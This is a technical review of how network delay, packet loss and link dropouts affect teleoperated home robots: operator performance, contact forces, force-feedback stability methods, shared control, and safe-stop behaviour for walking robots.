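In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten people steered a simulated wheeled robot with a joystick while the researchers delayed the commands by 0 to 500 ms and recorded the operators' brain activity. Speed and accuracy both declined as delay grew, and the first significant drop between neighbouring delay levels came between 200 and 300 ms. Brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 ms, in a way that suggests greater mental effort. A robot company that monitors only its operators' speed might therefore miss the delay at which the work starts to tire them.

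The paper also proposes 400 ms as a ceiling, because speed did not drop significantly between 400 and 500 ms. But ten participants are too few to show that speed had stopped falling. The confidence interval for the drop between 400 and 500 ms, the range of values compatible with the data, covers most of the interval for the significant drop between 200 and 300 ms.

### Uneven delay, lost commands and missing frames

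Most of these experiments held the delay steady or varied it around a fixed average. There is little evidence that variation in the delay (jitter) does harm beyond that of the delay itself. In Neumeier and colleagues' driving study, variable delay did not consistently make performance worse. Even so, a person can learn to stop a movement early when the picture always lags by the same amount, and this should be harder when the lag keeps changing.

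*Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026) offers a small hint in the other direction. Three operators steered a wire like those surgeons guide through blood vessels, over local, emulated and real remote networks. One emulated network was based on measurements of the real connection and had a similar typical delay. The operators succeeded in all nine attempts on each of these two networks, but the median time was 96 seconds on the emulated one and 111 seconds on the real one. The emulator may have missed some irregularity in the real connection, but with nine attempts on each, chance could also explain the difference.

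Lost commands have a clearer effect, which depends on how they are grouped. Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh compared packet loss, mostly in short bursts, with outages lasting up to several seconds. Both conditions had the same target share of missing commands.

| Share of commands lost | Time per peg, packet loss (s) | Time per peg, outages (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.4 | 28.9 |
| 30% | 26.6 | 47.4 |
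| 50% | 36.2 | 64.3 |

The console sent about 1,000 commands a second, so the grippers could still follow the hand when many commands were missing. During an outage, the grippers stopped. Students then made small movements to check whether the link was back.

Unpredictable outages caused the most mistakes. At the 30% level, outages lasted up to a second and the students made 67 errors, such as collisions and repeated attempts. At the 50% level, outages lasted up to two seconds, but the students made only 37 errors. The researchers attribute the higher number to short outages that came too irregularly for people to plan around. For a home robot, a connection with short, irregular outages could be riskier than one with longer outages, even though the longer ones waste more time.

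Video degrades at much lower rates of loss. The same paper cites a telesurgery trial over 2,000 kilometres in which losing 3 to 7% of packets corrupted the picture and distracted the operators. Each video frame needs many packets, as the previous section described, while a single packet can carry a complete hand command. A support team that sees "5% packet loss" in a robot's logs needs to know which stream lost the packets.

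A steady reduction in frame rate does less harm than the same amount of delay. *Effects of variation in system responsiveness on user performance in virtual environments*, an older paper posted online in 2025, reviews experiments that separated the two. Performance stopped improving above ten frames a second (100 ms between frames), but a delay of only 50 ms harmed it. A robot on a weak link could therefore drop from 30 frames a second to 15 if that kept the remaining frames on time. A freeze is different because the operator gets no new picture. None of the experiments described here froze the video during two-handed work in a headset.

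### Why no single limit holds

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* recommends keeping delay below about 100 ms and reports that further reductions bring little benefit. MacKenzie and Ware, however, measured a 16% increase in movement time at 75 ms. The number of trials may explain part of the disagreement. Each of MacKenzie and Ware's participants made 1,344 movements, including practice, enough to reveal a difference of a tenth of a second, while the robot experiment had ten trials per condition in a task that took many seconds.

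Training also changes the result. Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh found that novices made far more errors than the better performers as conditions got worse, and they cite an earlier study in which experienced surgeons kept up their performance at delays above 100 ms. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports that six operators who worked with a screen handled 2 to 4.5 times as many items an hour after five to seven weeks of practice. That test did not vary the delay, but such gains mean that a limit measured with beginners may be too strict for trained staff.

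Trained staff still get tired. In the same paper, sessions with a VR headset lasted 18.7 minutes on average before the operator reported discomfort, compared with about 62 minutes with a flat screen. The headset average excludes two sessions of 3 and 8 minutes as outliers, and would be 15.8 minutes if they were included. Nobody tested whether a slower link shortens the time further.

Some published delay figures are one-way and others are round-trip. An early experiment with ground robots, summarised by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, found that the direction of the delay made no difference, so the total is what matters for the operator. If an engineer mistakes a round-trip limit of 300 ms for a one-way limit, the operator gets a round-trip delay of 600 ms. If delay slowed the operator as much as it did in the peg task, the extra 300 ms would add 12 to 16 seconds per object.

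Added delay is also easy to confuse with total delay. A simulator may start at 33 ms, but the home robot in the previous section's budget starts at 192 ms, about 126 ms of which comes from outside the network. A 300 ms limit on total delay would leave about 174 ms for the network round trip, whereas 300 ms of added delay would bring the total to about 492 ms.

For household work, these results support a range of delays for each kind of task better than a single limit. At a total delay of about 200 ms, an operator can probably do most chores, though somewhat more slowly. By 300 to 500 ms, precise movements such as passing objects between hands become much slower and collisions more frequent, so the robot should limit its speed or avoid handling fragile things. Beyond that, move-and-wait still works for objects that don't move. These ranges assume light contact, since delay also affects [how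 hard the robot presses and whether its arm stays stable](#).

None of the experiments in the table took place in a home. The last column gives a comparable chore that remains untested there.

| Task and source | Delay | Observed effect | Never tested in a home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote manipulation, laboratory (Ferrell) | Transmission delay between the operator's control and the arm | Most operators moved and waited | Clearing a table over a very slow link |
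| Pointing with a mouse (MacKenzie and Ware) | 8 to 225 ms, hand to screen | 64% slower at 225 ms, with three times the errors | Reaching for a mug handle |
| Cutting and needle driving, surgery simulator (Xu and colleagues) | 0 to 1,000 ms | All accepted up to 300 ms, under 20% accepted 800 ms or more | Fine work such as fastening a button |
| Reaching a 2 cm target, robot simulation (*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*) | 0 to 800 ms, added to about 33 ms | 13 seconds became 26 at 200 ms and 62 at 800 ms | Gripping a small lid or knob |
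| Passing a peg between two grippers, surgery simulator (Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh) | Averages of 100 to 500 ms, added to commands only | 22 seconds became 48 at 500 ms, with many more collisions | Passing a wet glass from hand to hand |
| Remote ultrasound with a preview (*Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound*) | 500 ms | No significant loss of speed compared with no delay | Wiping a surface with a predicted view |
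| Steering a wheeled robot, simulation (Chen and colleagues) | 0 to 500 ms, added to commands only | First significant drop between 200 and 300 ms | Driving a robot through a doorway |
| Remote driving, simulator (Neumeier and colleagues) | 0, 150 or 300 ms added | Clearly worse at 300 ms in difficult scenarios | Moving around furniture and people |
| Remote driving, simulator (Trautmannsheimer and colleagues) | 100 or 300 ms, added to a round trip of 413 ms | More steering corrections at 300 ms, similar speed if the video was clear | Moving through a room on poor video |

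## Why does delay make contact with objects harder to control?

When a robot's hand touches something, the operator finds out late, and the hand keeps pressing in the meantime. This can crack a glass or tip over a cabinet, whereas delay in free space mostly slows the task. If the operator also feels the contact forces through the hand controls, delay can make the robot's hand bounce against the object, harder each time.

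### How hard the hand presses before the operator reacts

Engineers often program a robot arm to behave as if a spring connected its hand to the position the operator commands. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) compares this method, called impedance control, to a virtual spring and damper. The spring's stiffness is the force it produces for each metre of stretch. If a counter blocks the hand while the commanded position keeps moving into the counter, the virtual spring stretches and the hand presses harder.

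In *Bilateral Teleoperation with Compliant 6-DOF Pose-and-Force Sensing*, Feng, Huang and Chen (2026) measured the force a robot arm exerts when blocked by placing a rigid plate in its path, 8 millimetres before its target. The arm's stiffness was 500 newtons per metre (N/m). The steady force matched the stiffness multiplied by the distance the arm still had to go, which is about 4 N, or the weight of a 400-gram object.

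With a live operator, the commanded position keeps moving for the whole of the round-trip delay and the operator's reaction time, so

force ≈ stiffness × hand speed × (round-trip delay + reaction time)

Suppose the hand moves at 0.1 m/s with a stiffness of 500 N/m, the round-trip delay is 0.25 seconds and the operator takes another 0.25 seconds to react. The commanded position ends up 5 centimetres inside the counter, and the hand presses with 25 N, about the weight of two and a half litres of water. Without the round-trip delay, the force would be 12.5 N. The table gives the force in newtons for other delays and stiffnesses, at the same speed and reaction time.

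| Round-trip delay (ms) | 300 N/m | 500 N/m | 3,000 N/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 75 |
| 250 | 15 | 25 | 150 |
| 500 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 225 |
| 1,000 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 375 |

The calculation assumes that the counter is fixed and rigid, that the operator's hand moves at a steady speed and stops at once, and that the operator starts to react as soon as the contact appears on the screen. It also leaves out the arm's momentum and any force limit in its software. If the arm pressed on a cushion as stiff as itself instead of the counter, the cushion would take half the compression and the force would be half of the 25 N. A 350-gram mug would start to slide along a shelf at one or two newtons, so a late stop is more likely to push it off the shelf than to crush it.

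The assumption about the operator is optimistic. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration* (2026) includes a small pilot study in which operators tried to copy demonstrations with a box, a mixer and a waffle iron. They had no touch feedback and had to judge contact by sight, but their view was often blocked. Their grasps were fragile, and small errors in timing or force often led to failure. If an operator in the worked example needed an extra half-second to notice the contact, the force would double to 50 N.

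A stretched virtual spring can also release suddenly. *FACTR* (2025) describes this in tests where operators pivoted objects and lifted boxes without force feedback. The arm often lost contact, and the accumulated position error then produced large motor forces and abrupt movements above the arm's speed limits. A robot hand pulling on a stuck kitchen drawer could similarly lurch backwards when the drawer comes free.

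### How delayed force feedback causes vibration

In bilateral teleoperation, the robot sends back the contact forces it measures, and motors in the hand controls reproduce them so that the operator can feel them. Those forces move the operator's hand slightly, the movement becomes the next command, and the command changes the contact force. This loop can start to vibrate without the operator intending it. According to *Stability and Transparency in Mixed Reality Bilateral Human Teleoperation* (2024), even a small delay can destabilise an otherwise stable system.

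Delay makes a springy contact return more energy than it takes in. As the hand moves into the object, the force on it matches an earlier, shallower position, so the resistance is too weak. As the hand moves out, the force matches an earlier, deeper position, so the push is too strong. Damping, which resists motion in proportion to its speed, has to absorb the extra energy. If there is too little damping, each bounce is larger than the last.

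A short calculation gives the amount. Let x be how far the hand has moved into the object, v its speed, K the stiffness and T the delay. The delayed spring force is −K × x(t − T). Over a short delay, the earlier position is roughly the present one minus the distance covered since, x(t) − T × v(t), so

force ≈ −K × x + K × T × v

The −K × x part is an ordinary spring. The K × T × v part pushes in the direction of motion, so it cancels an amount of damping equal to K × T. If the system has damping b, the vibration dies away only when

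b > K × T, or K < b / T

With damping of 5 N·s/m and a delay of 100 ms, the stiffness has to stay below about 50 N/m. At that stiffness, a 5 N push sinks 10 centimetres, so a stone worktop would feel like a loose spring. Solving the delayed equation without the approximation gives a limit between 50 and 79 N/m, depending on the mass of the hand control. Operators can work with a 100 ms delay, as the previous section showed, but it rules out a realistic sense of touch unless the designers add damping or change the method.

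In *Stability Boundary and Transparency for Haptic Rendering*, Díaz, Gil and Hulin trace this condition to a 1990 study and extend it into a general rule that the highest stable stiffness equals the total damping divided by the total delay. They tested the rule by running two machines against a simulated wall, with nobody holding them. For one machine, with damping of 4.6 N·s/m and a delay of 12 ms, the rule gives a stiffness limit of about 370 N/m. The measurements matched the rule at delays of 3 to 12 ms.

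Díaz and colleagues also warn against using the rule for delays of hundreds of milliseconds, which are common in teleoperation. The rule holds only while the software adds fairly little damping, because that damping also passes through the delayed loop. The 50 N/m figure therefore shows the scale of the problem and is not a design value. A person's grip also adds damping, so the limit with a real operator would be somewhat higher than calculated.

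### Passivity and the methods that rely on it

An object is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has received. A real spring, a sponge and a kitchen door are passive. If every part of a teleoperation system is passive, the whole system is too, and a vibration has no source of energy to grow. A link that only delays forces and speeds is not passive, so it can supply that energy. Much of the research on bilateral teleoperation tries to make such links passive.

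Anderson and Spong (1989), in *Bilateral control of teleoperators with time delay*, borrowed a method from the theory of electrical transmission lines, and Niemeyer and Slotine developed it into "wave variables" in 1991. The operator's station and the robot no longer exchange plain speeds and forces. Each combines its speed v and force F into a wave, using a constant c that the designer chooses:

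outgoing wave: u = (c × v + F) / √(2c)

returning wave: w = (c × v − F) / √(2c)

The power entering the link is force times speed, which these definitions make equal to (u² − w²) / 2. Each wave therefore carries energy that can never be negative. A constant delay stores that energy for a while and delivers the same amount later, so the link cannot create energy. *Contraction Analysis of Time-Delayed Communications Using Simplified Wave Variables* uses a simpler version, in which each wave is the sum or difference of a motion term and a force term.

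Anderson and Spong's method is stable for any time delay, according to the abstract, but the proof requires the delay to stay constant. *Beyond Wave Variables* (2025) lists this among the method's simplifying assumptions. When the delay grows on a home network, the robot has to hold or repeat the last wave until the next one arrives, and more energy can come out than was put in. A buffer could keep the delay constant, but only by delaying every packet as much as the slowest one it has to allow for.

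Wave variables also make contact feel less real. The constant c sets a compromise between stability and transparency, which is how faithfully the controls reproduce what the robot touches. In experiments reported in *Passive Stability and Adaptive Control of Teleoperated System using Wave Variables* (2024), forces and speeds oscillated without settling when the delay was long. The paper uses a predictor at each end to correct this, but that adds a new source of error.

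Hannaford and Ryu's time-domain passivity control, published in 2002, adds damping only when the system needs it. Software keeps a running total of the energy that has gone in and come out. While the total is positive, it does nothing. When more has come out than went in, it adds enough drag to absorb the excess. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Trading Transparency for Stability*, give the calculation for a loop that runs every millisecond:

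drag coefficient = energy excess / (speed² × time step)

If the excess energy is half a millijoule and the operator's hand is moving at 0.1 m/s, the controls have to resist with 5 N for one millisecond to absorb it. At 0.01 m/s, they would need 50 N, far more than the roughly 8 N that Zhou and Li's hand controller can sustain. The system then has to delay the correction or spread it over many steps, and the operator feels drag that does not come from the object. Zhou and Li cite a space experiment in which the method still worked over a long distance, with a delay of 800 ms.

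Díaz and colleagues point out that passivity is a stricter requirement than stability. A slightly non-passive system can still be stable, so a designer who insists on passivity gives up some stiffness or realism that would have been safe.

### Wiping, insertion and heavy contact under delay

Feng and colleagues ran the test closest to wiping a surface. An operator pressed a robot arm onto a rigid plate with about 3 N, dragged it sideways and lifted it off, three times in a row, while software simulated a poor network. At average delays of 40 and 80 ms, nothing vibrated noticeably. With an average delay of 120 ms, variation of 40 ms and 1% packet loss, the contact force and the operator's hand oscillated mildly during the drag. The oscillation did not grow, but the researchers describe the system as near its stability limit and warn that stiffer contact or a worse network could make it unstable.

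Feng and colleagues achieved this with heavy damping. With less damping, forces that varied about 1.5 times a second reached the operator's side roughly three times too strong. More damping reduced this amplification but made the controls slower. Even on the 40 ms network, the returning force lagged by about 200 ms in total, so the network accounted for only part of the lag. They consider the result good enough for polishing or careful assembly but too slow for quick movements through the air.

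Insertion can tolerate much longer delays if the operator is patient. *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024) tested a peg-in-hole task with force feedback, 20 times at each delay. A one-second round-trip delay did not change performance. At two seconds, the success rate of the assembly step fell from 90% to 65%, which the paper attributes to operators feeling the contact forces late. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few attempts.

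Delay can make a teleoperated robot press too hard even when its controller remains stable. In *Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Systems with Enhanced Transparency* (2025), an operator controlled a machine far larger than a person. The peak contact force rose from 779 N without delay to 1,639 N with a constant delay of 150 ms, although the controller remained stable. When the delay varied between 0 and 150 ms, the peak was 1,172 N. No home robot exerts such forces, but a proportional increase in a small arm's force could still break a wine glass.

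Delay barely affects some contact tasks. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots*, operators reached the target in 53 of 54 attempts to guide a wire, and a robot malfunction caused the only failure. On the slowest link, commands took about 390 ms and video about 520 ms, yet the median attempt took 107 seconds, compared with 126 seconds on the local connection. Practice may explain why operators were slower on the local connection. A guidewire also bends when it meets resistance, so a late stop does less damage than it would with a rigid gripper. A cloth or sponge may give a household robot some of the same protection.

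### Soft arms and force limits

A robot can control contact force without waiting for the network. The simplest way is to make the arm less stiff, which reduces the force proportionally in the worked example. *Stiffness Copilot* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of reducing stiffness. Eighteen people used hand movements to control a robot arm that wiped a mark off a vase, inserted a gear-shaped peg with 0.3 millimetres of clearance, and opened a cabinet door. They had no force feedback, and the researchers added no delay.

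The participants tried a soft arm (300 N/m), a stiff arm (3,000 N/m) and one whose stiffness a program adjusted 90 times a second from wrist-camera images. The program softens the arm in directions where the surroundings are rigid and stiffens it in the others. When the arm wipes a vase, for example, it is soft towards the surface and stiff along it.

| Task | Arm | Average peak force (N) | Success rate | Time (s) |
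|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a vase | Soft | 61 | 76% | 31 |
| | Stiff | 117 | 24% | 34 |
| | Adjusted | 59 | 87% | 25 |
| Inserting a peg | Soft | 49 | 67% | 35 |
| | Stiff | 81 | 70% | 22 |
| | Adjusted | 33 | 81% | 24 |
| Opening a door | Soft | 41 | 83% | 25 |
| | Stiff | 101 | 31% | 19 |
| | Adjusted | 64 | 70% | 15 |

A soft arm was gentler but generally slower, and participants described it as slow or even "delayed". An owner with a poor connection would experience network delay as well. The adjusted arm avoided most of the soft arm's slowness, but the soft arm opened the door with less force and failed less often. The researchers did not test the program on objects it had not seen in training.

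These results also show that the spring formula is better for identifying what makes force rise than for predicting how much force a particular robot will produce. The stiff arm was ten times as stiff as the soft one, but its peak forces were only 1.6 to 2.5 times as high. Participants probably moved more carefully with the stiff arm, and its emergency stop may have cut off the hardest presses.

A designer can also cap the force directly. With a 10 N cap, the robot in the worked example could not press harder than 10 N, however long the delay. But it is hard to choose a cap that is safe and still lets the robot do the job. Zhou and Li's cabinet, which weighed 12 kilograms and stood loose on a table, needed a pull of 14 to 22 N to open its door. Above about 30 N, the door jammed in its frame and the cabinet began to move. A 10 N cap would have been too low to open this door, and a suitable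 cap would have had to be between 22 N and about 30 N.

The system measures the cabinet's weight, shape and friction in about eight seconds and uses them to calculate the limit. The hand controls push back before the operator reaches it. Five operators made 25 attempts with ordinary position control and 25 with the full system. With the full system, success rose from 72% to 96%, the average peak force fell from 31 to 21 N, and the cabinet moved 0.9 millimetres instead of 9.4. The force operators felt was slightly inaccurate near the limit, but the researchers consider the error too small to notice.

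Zhou and Li ran the experiment over a local connection and list delay and packet loss as an open problem. According to the spring formula, a slow link would let the force build for longer before the operator reacts. With a stiffness of 500 N/m and a speed of 0.1 m/s, a round-trip delay of 0.35 seconds and a reaction time of 0.25 seconds would be enough for the force to reach 30 N, at which the cabinet moves. A cap on the robot itself should still work at that delay, but the warning push on the operator's hand would come late.

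### Predictive displays

A predictive display shows the operator an estimate of the present instead of the delayed picture. Early systems calculated from the robot's commands where it should be and drew it there, according to *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026). Newer ones use machine learning to generate the missing video frames. Another approach shows a virtual copy of the robot that responds at once. *XR Prototyping of Mixed Reality Visualizations* (2024) cites a study with three seconds of delay in which such a copy made the robot easier to use and reduced the operators' workload. The operators preferred the copy for planning long movements and a predicted view for short, precise ones.

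Prediction can also be used for touch. A Smith predictor runs a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings at the operator's end to estimate the forces the operator would feel without the delay (*Predictive Relative-Velocity Steering for Safe Robotic Manipulator Teleoperation in Dynamic Environments*, 2026). Model-mediated teleoperation builds a local model of the surface from the robot's measurements, and the operator feels that model immediately. In *Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound*, adding a predicted image to such a system helped people press more evenly.

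However, the model can be wrong. If it places the shelf a centimetre too low, the operator sees and feels free space while the real hand is already pressing on the wood. With the 500 N/m arm, that centimetre produces 5 N of force. Kokkinis, Hernandez Herranz and Zhang (2026) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Assistance for Resilient Haptic Teleoperation over a 5G Network* that the force in the operator's hand may also change abruptly when a correction arrives over the network. The method suits ultrasound because the probe stays on one smooth surface, but a dish rack full of wet plates would need a new model every few seconds.

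### Shared control

In shared control, the operator decides what to do and the robot handles part of the movement, such as how hard to grip. *Self-Sensing Compliant Anthropomorphic Hand for Speed-Dictated Shared Force Control in Teleoperation* (2026) describes a robot hand with a spring in the drive of each finger. The operator wears a headset and gets only video feedback. When a finger touches something, its spring stretches. The controller waits briefly to confirm that the signal is not noise, then takes over the grip and holds its force at a level set by how fast the finger was closing. This keeps the fingers from squeezing harder while the operator waits for delayed video.

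*Language Conditioned Multi-Finger Dexterous Manipulation Enabled by Physical Compliance* (2024) reports far fewer failures when the robot hand maintained the contact force on its own. But *DexTeleop-0* (2026) reports mixed results for a system that adjusts finger forces during two-handed work. Compared with a simpler force-tracking method, it raised beginners' success at fitting gears together from 28% to 44%. In a peg task, beginners pressed more lightly with it but inserted the peg in 52% of attempts, down from 64% with the simpler method. Inserting a peg requires some force, so a robot that reduces the force at the wrong moment can undo the operator's attempt.

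Neither of those comparisons measured the effect of a slow link. Kokkinis and colleagues did, on a real 5G network that they deliberately congested, although the task was a video game. One operator steered a spaceship with a force-feedback device and had to avoid an invisible zone that slowed the ship. A trained program ran next to the game and mixed its own commands with the operator's:

applied command = (1 − β) × operator's delayed command + β × program's current command

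Here β is the program's share of control. The program always acted on the current state of the game, while the operator acted on an old one. On the congested network, the median round trip was 113 ms, and the delay grew by 5.5 ms with each second of play. The program's help cut the average completion time by 20.6%. Assisted play on the congested network was even faster than unassisted play on a network that gave the game's data priority, which reduced the round trip to 16 ms.

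The experiment had one operator and involved no physical contact, so it is weak evidence about teleoperation in a kitchen. It does support making the fastest decisions on the robot's side of the link, which would also help a robot that has to [finish a task after losing its operator](#).

### What home robots are known to use

Local compliance is the only one of these remedies clearly linked to a home robot in public accounts. NEO's soft body and the force control in its hands both work without the network. Its operators seem to feel no contact forces, so delayed force feedback should not cause vibration, and the robot does not need wave variables or passivity control. The robot can still press too hard before the operator reacts. It is unclear from public accounts how stiff NEO's arms are, whether its software caps their force, or whether the operator's headset shows a prediction.

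*GentleHumanoid* (2025) describes software that makes the upper body of another humanoid, the Unitree G1, yield when pushed and limits its contact forces. In hugging tests with pressure-sensing pads, the forces stayed within bounds even when the robot was out of position, while the forces under other controllers grew or became unstable. Operators steered the robot's walking with a joystick and triggered prepared movements, but the researchers left full-body teleoperation for future work.

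## Is it safe for the robot to stop when the link drops?

Stopping is usually safe for a robot with a stable base and empty hands. It is riskier when the robot has to balance, is holding something or has a person depending on it. The watchdog timer only determines when the fallback begins, so designers still have to choose what the robot's legs or wheels, arms and fingers do next.

### What "stop" can mean

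IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for users of its robot arms. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brakes the machine under control but leaves the power on.

The choice matters even for an arm bolted to a table. According to ManualsLib's *Glossaries*, each joint may brake as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path. A hand carrying a full glass could tilt it as the arm stops.

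A home robot could also release its grip or lower itself into a stable posture, such as sitting or kneeling. The table lists the expected effect of each action, inferred from the definitions. The wheeled robot in the table has a base that stays upright without power, unlike a two-wheeled base that has to balance.

| Action | Wheeled robot | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power at once (category 0) | The base rolls or brakes to a halt, and the arm sags unless its joints have brakes | The legs give way and the robot falls |
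| Brake, then cut power (category 1) | The robot comes to rest before the arm can sag | The robot halts, then falls when the power goes off, unless it has already sat down |
| Brake and hold under power (category 2) | Everything stays in place until the battery runs out | The robot stands for as long as its balance software, sensors and battery work |
| Release the grip | The object drops | The object drops, and the sudden loss of weight disturbs the robot's balance |
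| Sink to a stable posture | The arm or torso comes down | The robot sits or kneels and can then switch off, if the floor is clear |

1X's NEO would probably sag without power. 1X's page *NEO* lists 95% backdrivability for the robot's joint drives and does not list joint brakes. Backdrivability measures how easily an outside force can move a joint. It makes an arm gentle when someone bumps into it, but it also means a heavy object could pull the arm down once the motors switch off.

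### The case for stopping

A robot needs very little software to hold still. The controller needs joint readings and, on a walking robot, balance measurements, but it does not have to recognise a glass or predict what a toddler will do next. If the robot had an operator because its software could not do the chore, carrying on after the link drops would leave that same software to finish the chore unsupervised.

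A stationary robot is also predictable. People can walk around it, and an operator who reconnects finds the scene much as it was. In the toy duck experiment described earlier, the arm held its last position whenever commands stopped, and the operator still finished every trial.

Engineers can test a stop more thoroughly than a robot's judgement. They can cut the link at a hundred points in a chore and measure each time whether the robot came to rest, how long it took and how far it moved. A robot that keeps working without the link has many more ways to go wrong, because each decision leads to a new situation.

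### Balance during a stop

For most machines, the safe state is with the power off. A walking robot falls without power, so its safe state is standing still while its motors keep it balanced. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

The Siemens researchers tested what happens when a humanoid loses communication. A Unitree G1 moved small cubes around a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres while an external safety controller supervised it. The researchers switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the wired connection and stopped the controller, each in three separate trials. The robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials.

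This is the most direct evidence that a walking robot can stop safely after link loss, but it comes from an industrial cell. With only 12 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 22%. Even a very low rate could matter in a home with poor Wi-Fi. The earlier rough estimate for a 200 ms timeout was 17 stops an hour. At that rate, a robot that fell in one stop out of 1,000 would fall about once every 59 hours of teleoperation.

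A walking robot also travels some distance before it stops. At NEO's listed walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, a robot that took 0.2 seconds to detect the loss and another second to slow down evenly would travel about a metre. Braking harder would shorten this distance but could tip the robot over. Ding and colleagues point out that a robot with one foot in the air generally can't freeze until it puts the foot down.

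Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their stop to category 1, but the G1 still needs power after it has halted, as in category 2. According to *Stop Category*, from the supplier wenglor's glossary, a category 2 stop is not allowed for shutting down a machine when there is danger. Holding still under power depends on the battery, sensors and software all working, whereas a machine that is safe without power stays safe if any of them fails.

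Speed makes a safe stop harder. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stopping program for the G1 and tested it from moments in recordings of human movement, including some unlike those it was trained on. In simulation, the robot stopped without falling in 96.4% of 179,650 cases. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres a second and dropped at around 2 to 3 metres a second. NEO walks at less than 2 metres a second, but it is a different robot, and its listed top running speed is 6.2 metres a second.

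Long and colleagues argue that forcing an upright stop can be worse than a controlled fall. Their system therefore estimates two quantities before it commits to stopping: the probability P that the stop will succeed, and a danger value V that reflects the robot's height, tilt and speed. It tries to stop upright only if

P ≥ 0.90 and V ≤ −0.34

for every one of its most recent readings. Otherwise, the motors switch to damping, in which they resist movement without trying to hold a position, so the robot goes down more slowly than it would without power. In a separate simulated test, the researchers triggered stops near the riskiest moment of 59 movements, such as walking, dancing and running. The stop failed in 9 of 510 trials when the highest danger value was 0.6 or less, and in 45 of 50 when it was at least 0.85.

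The arms can make a stop fail even when the legs are stable. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) recorded a G1 picking up an object, carrying it and putting it down. They then restarted the task in simulation from many points in the recordings and triggered a stop at each one. When the stops were evenly spaced, the robot fell or hit something in about 35% of them. In runs simulated from the start, the figure was about 28%.

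The dangerous moments clustered around picking up and putting down objects. Sun and colleagues' stopping program moves the robot to a standing pose with its arms in a default position, without accounting for its surroundings. In a typical failure, the legs stayed still while the upper body collided with something. This helps explain why the results look so much worse than the 12 successes of Ding and colleagues, who measured whether the robot reached a stable standstill. A home robot with its hand inside a dishwasher should leave its arm where it is, because moving to a default pose could sweep the hand into the glasses.

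Floor friction also matters. Raising it in the simulation increased the share of unsafe moments from 30.5% to 36.8%. The researchers attribute this to the feet gripping the floor while the body keeps moving, which tips the robot over the edge of its feet. A kitchen with smooth tiles and a rubber mat would have both low-friction and high-friction surfaces.

Sun and colleagues also trained a program to predict whether a stop would be safe. On new recordings from the real robot, it identified 94% of unsafe moments but only 70% of safe ones, so a robot that stopped at every warning would interrupt a lot of harmless work. On a weak link, a robot could instead use the prediction to delay a risky movement until the connection improved.

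### Five interrupted chores

The experiments above did not include the five situations in the next table, so the hazards listed there are inferred from reasoning and simple physics. The table uses one column for cutting power immediately and for braking before cutting power, because both leave the robot without power. Braking first prevents a sudden jerk but only delays a fall.

| Interrupted task | Power off, at once or after braking | Hold under power | Release the grip | Sink to a stable posture |
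|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a hot pan | The pan tips as the arm sags or the robot falls | Hard braking spills the contents, and the pan stays hot within reach | The pan falls and splashes | The pan tilts or ends up at a child's height |
| Holding a glass over a hard floor | The fingers may loosen, and a walking robot may fall on the broken glass | A wet glass may slip slowly | The glass breaks | The glass has less far to fall |
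| Gripping an object a child is pulling | A walking robot may fall on the child | The child may hurt a hand or topple the robot | The child may stumble backwards | The robot comes down near the child |
| Supporting a person who leans on it | The person loses the support, and the robot may fall on them | The robot may tip if the person shifts | The person may fall if the hand was supporting them | The support sinks away |
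| Standing on a stair | A walking robot tumbles | The robot blocks the stair and may run out of battery | The robot may lose its hold on the handrail | The robot may miss the step as it sits down |

If the robot cuts power or lets go, any harm mostly comes within a second or two. Sinking takes a few seconds. If the robot holds still, the hazard can rise or fall for as long as the outage lasts.

With a hot pan, the first danger is the braking itself. The surface of the liquid tilts as the pan slows, and in steady braking it rises at the front edge by approximately

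rise = pan radius × braking / gravity

In a pan 24 centimetres wide, braking at 5 m/s² raises the liquid by about 6 centimetres, and a sudden stop can raise it further. Braking at 1 m/s² raises it by only about 1.2 centimetres, but a pan moving at half a metre a second then needs 12.5 centimetres to stop instead of 2.5. Once the robot has stopped, holding the pan gets safer as it cools, provided nobody walks into it. NEO should not face this case, because 1X excludes hot objects.

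If the link drops while the robot is holding a glass, the glass is safest if the hand keeps its grip. The risk of dropping it then grows slowly as the motors warm up, the battery drains or a wet surface starts to slip. Lowering the hand from 1 metre to 10 centimetres above the floor would cut the impact energy by 90% if the glass fell, even if the robot then had to wait for help. The robot would need to know that the space below was empty before lowering its hand.

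For an object that a child is pulling, holding can become dangerous within seconds. An arm that behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 500 N/m pulls back with 30 N if the child moves the object 6 centimetres. The horizontal force needed to tip a robot that stands rigidly is

tipping force = weight × distance from centre to foot edge / height of the pull

A child pulling at a height of 1 metre could tip a 30-kilogram robot like NEO with a force of about 29 N if the robot's weight is centred 10 centimetres behind its toes. A balancing robot could lean back or take a step, but then it would be moving close to the child. Loosening the grip gradually is probably better, unless the object is heavy, hot or sharp.

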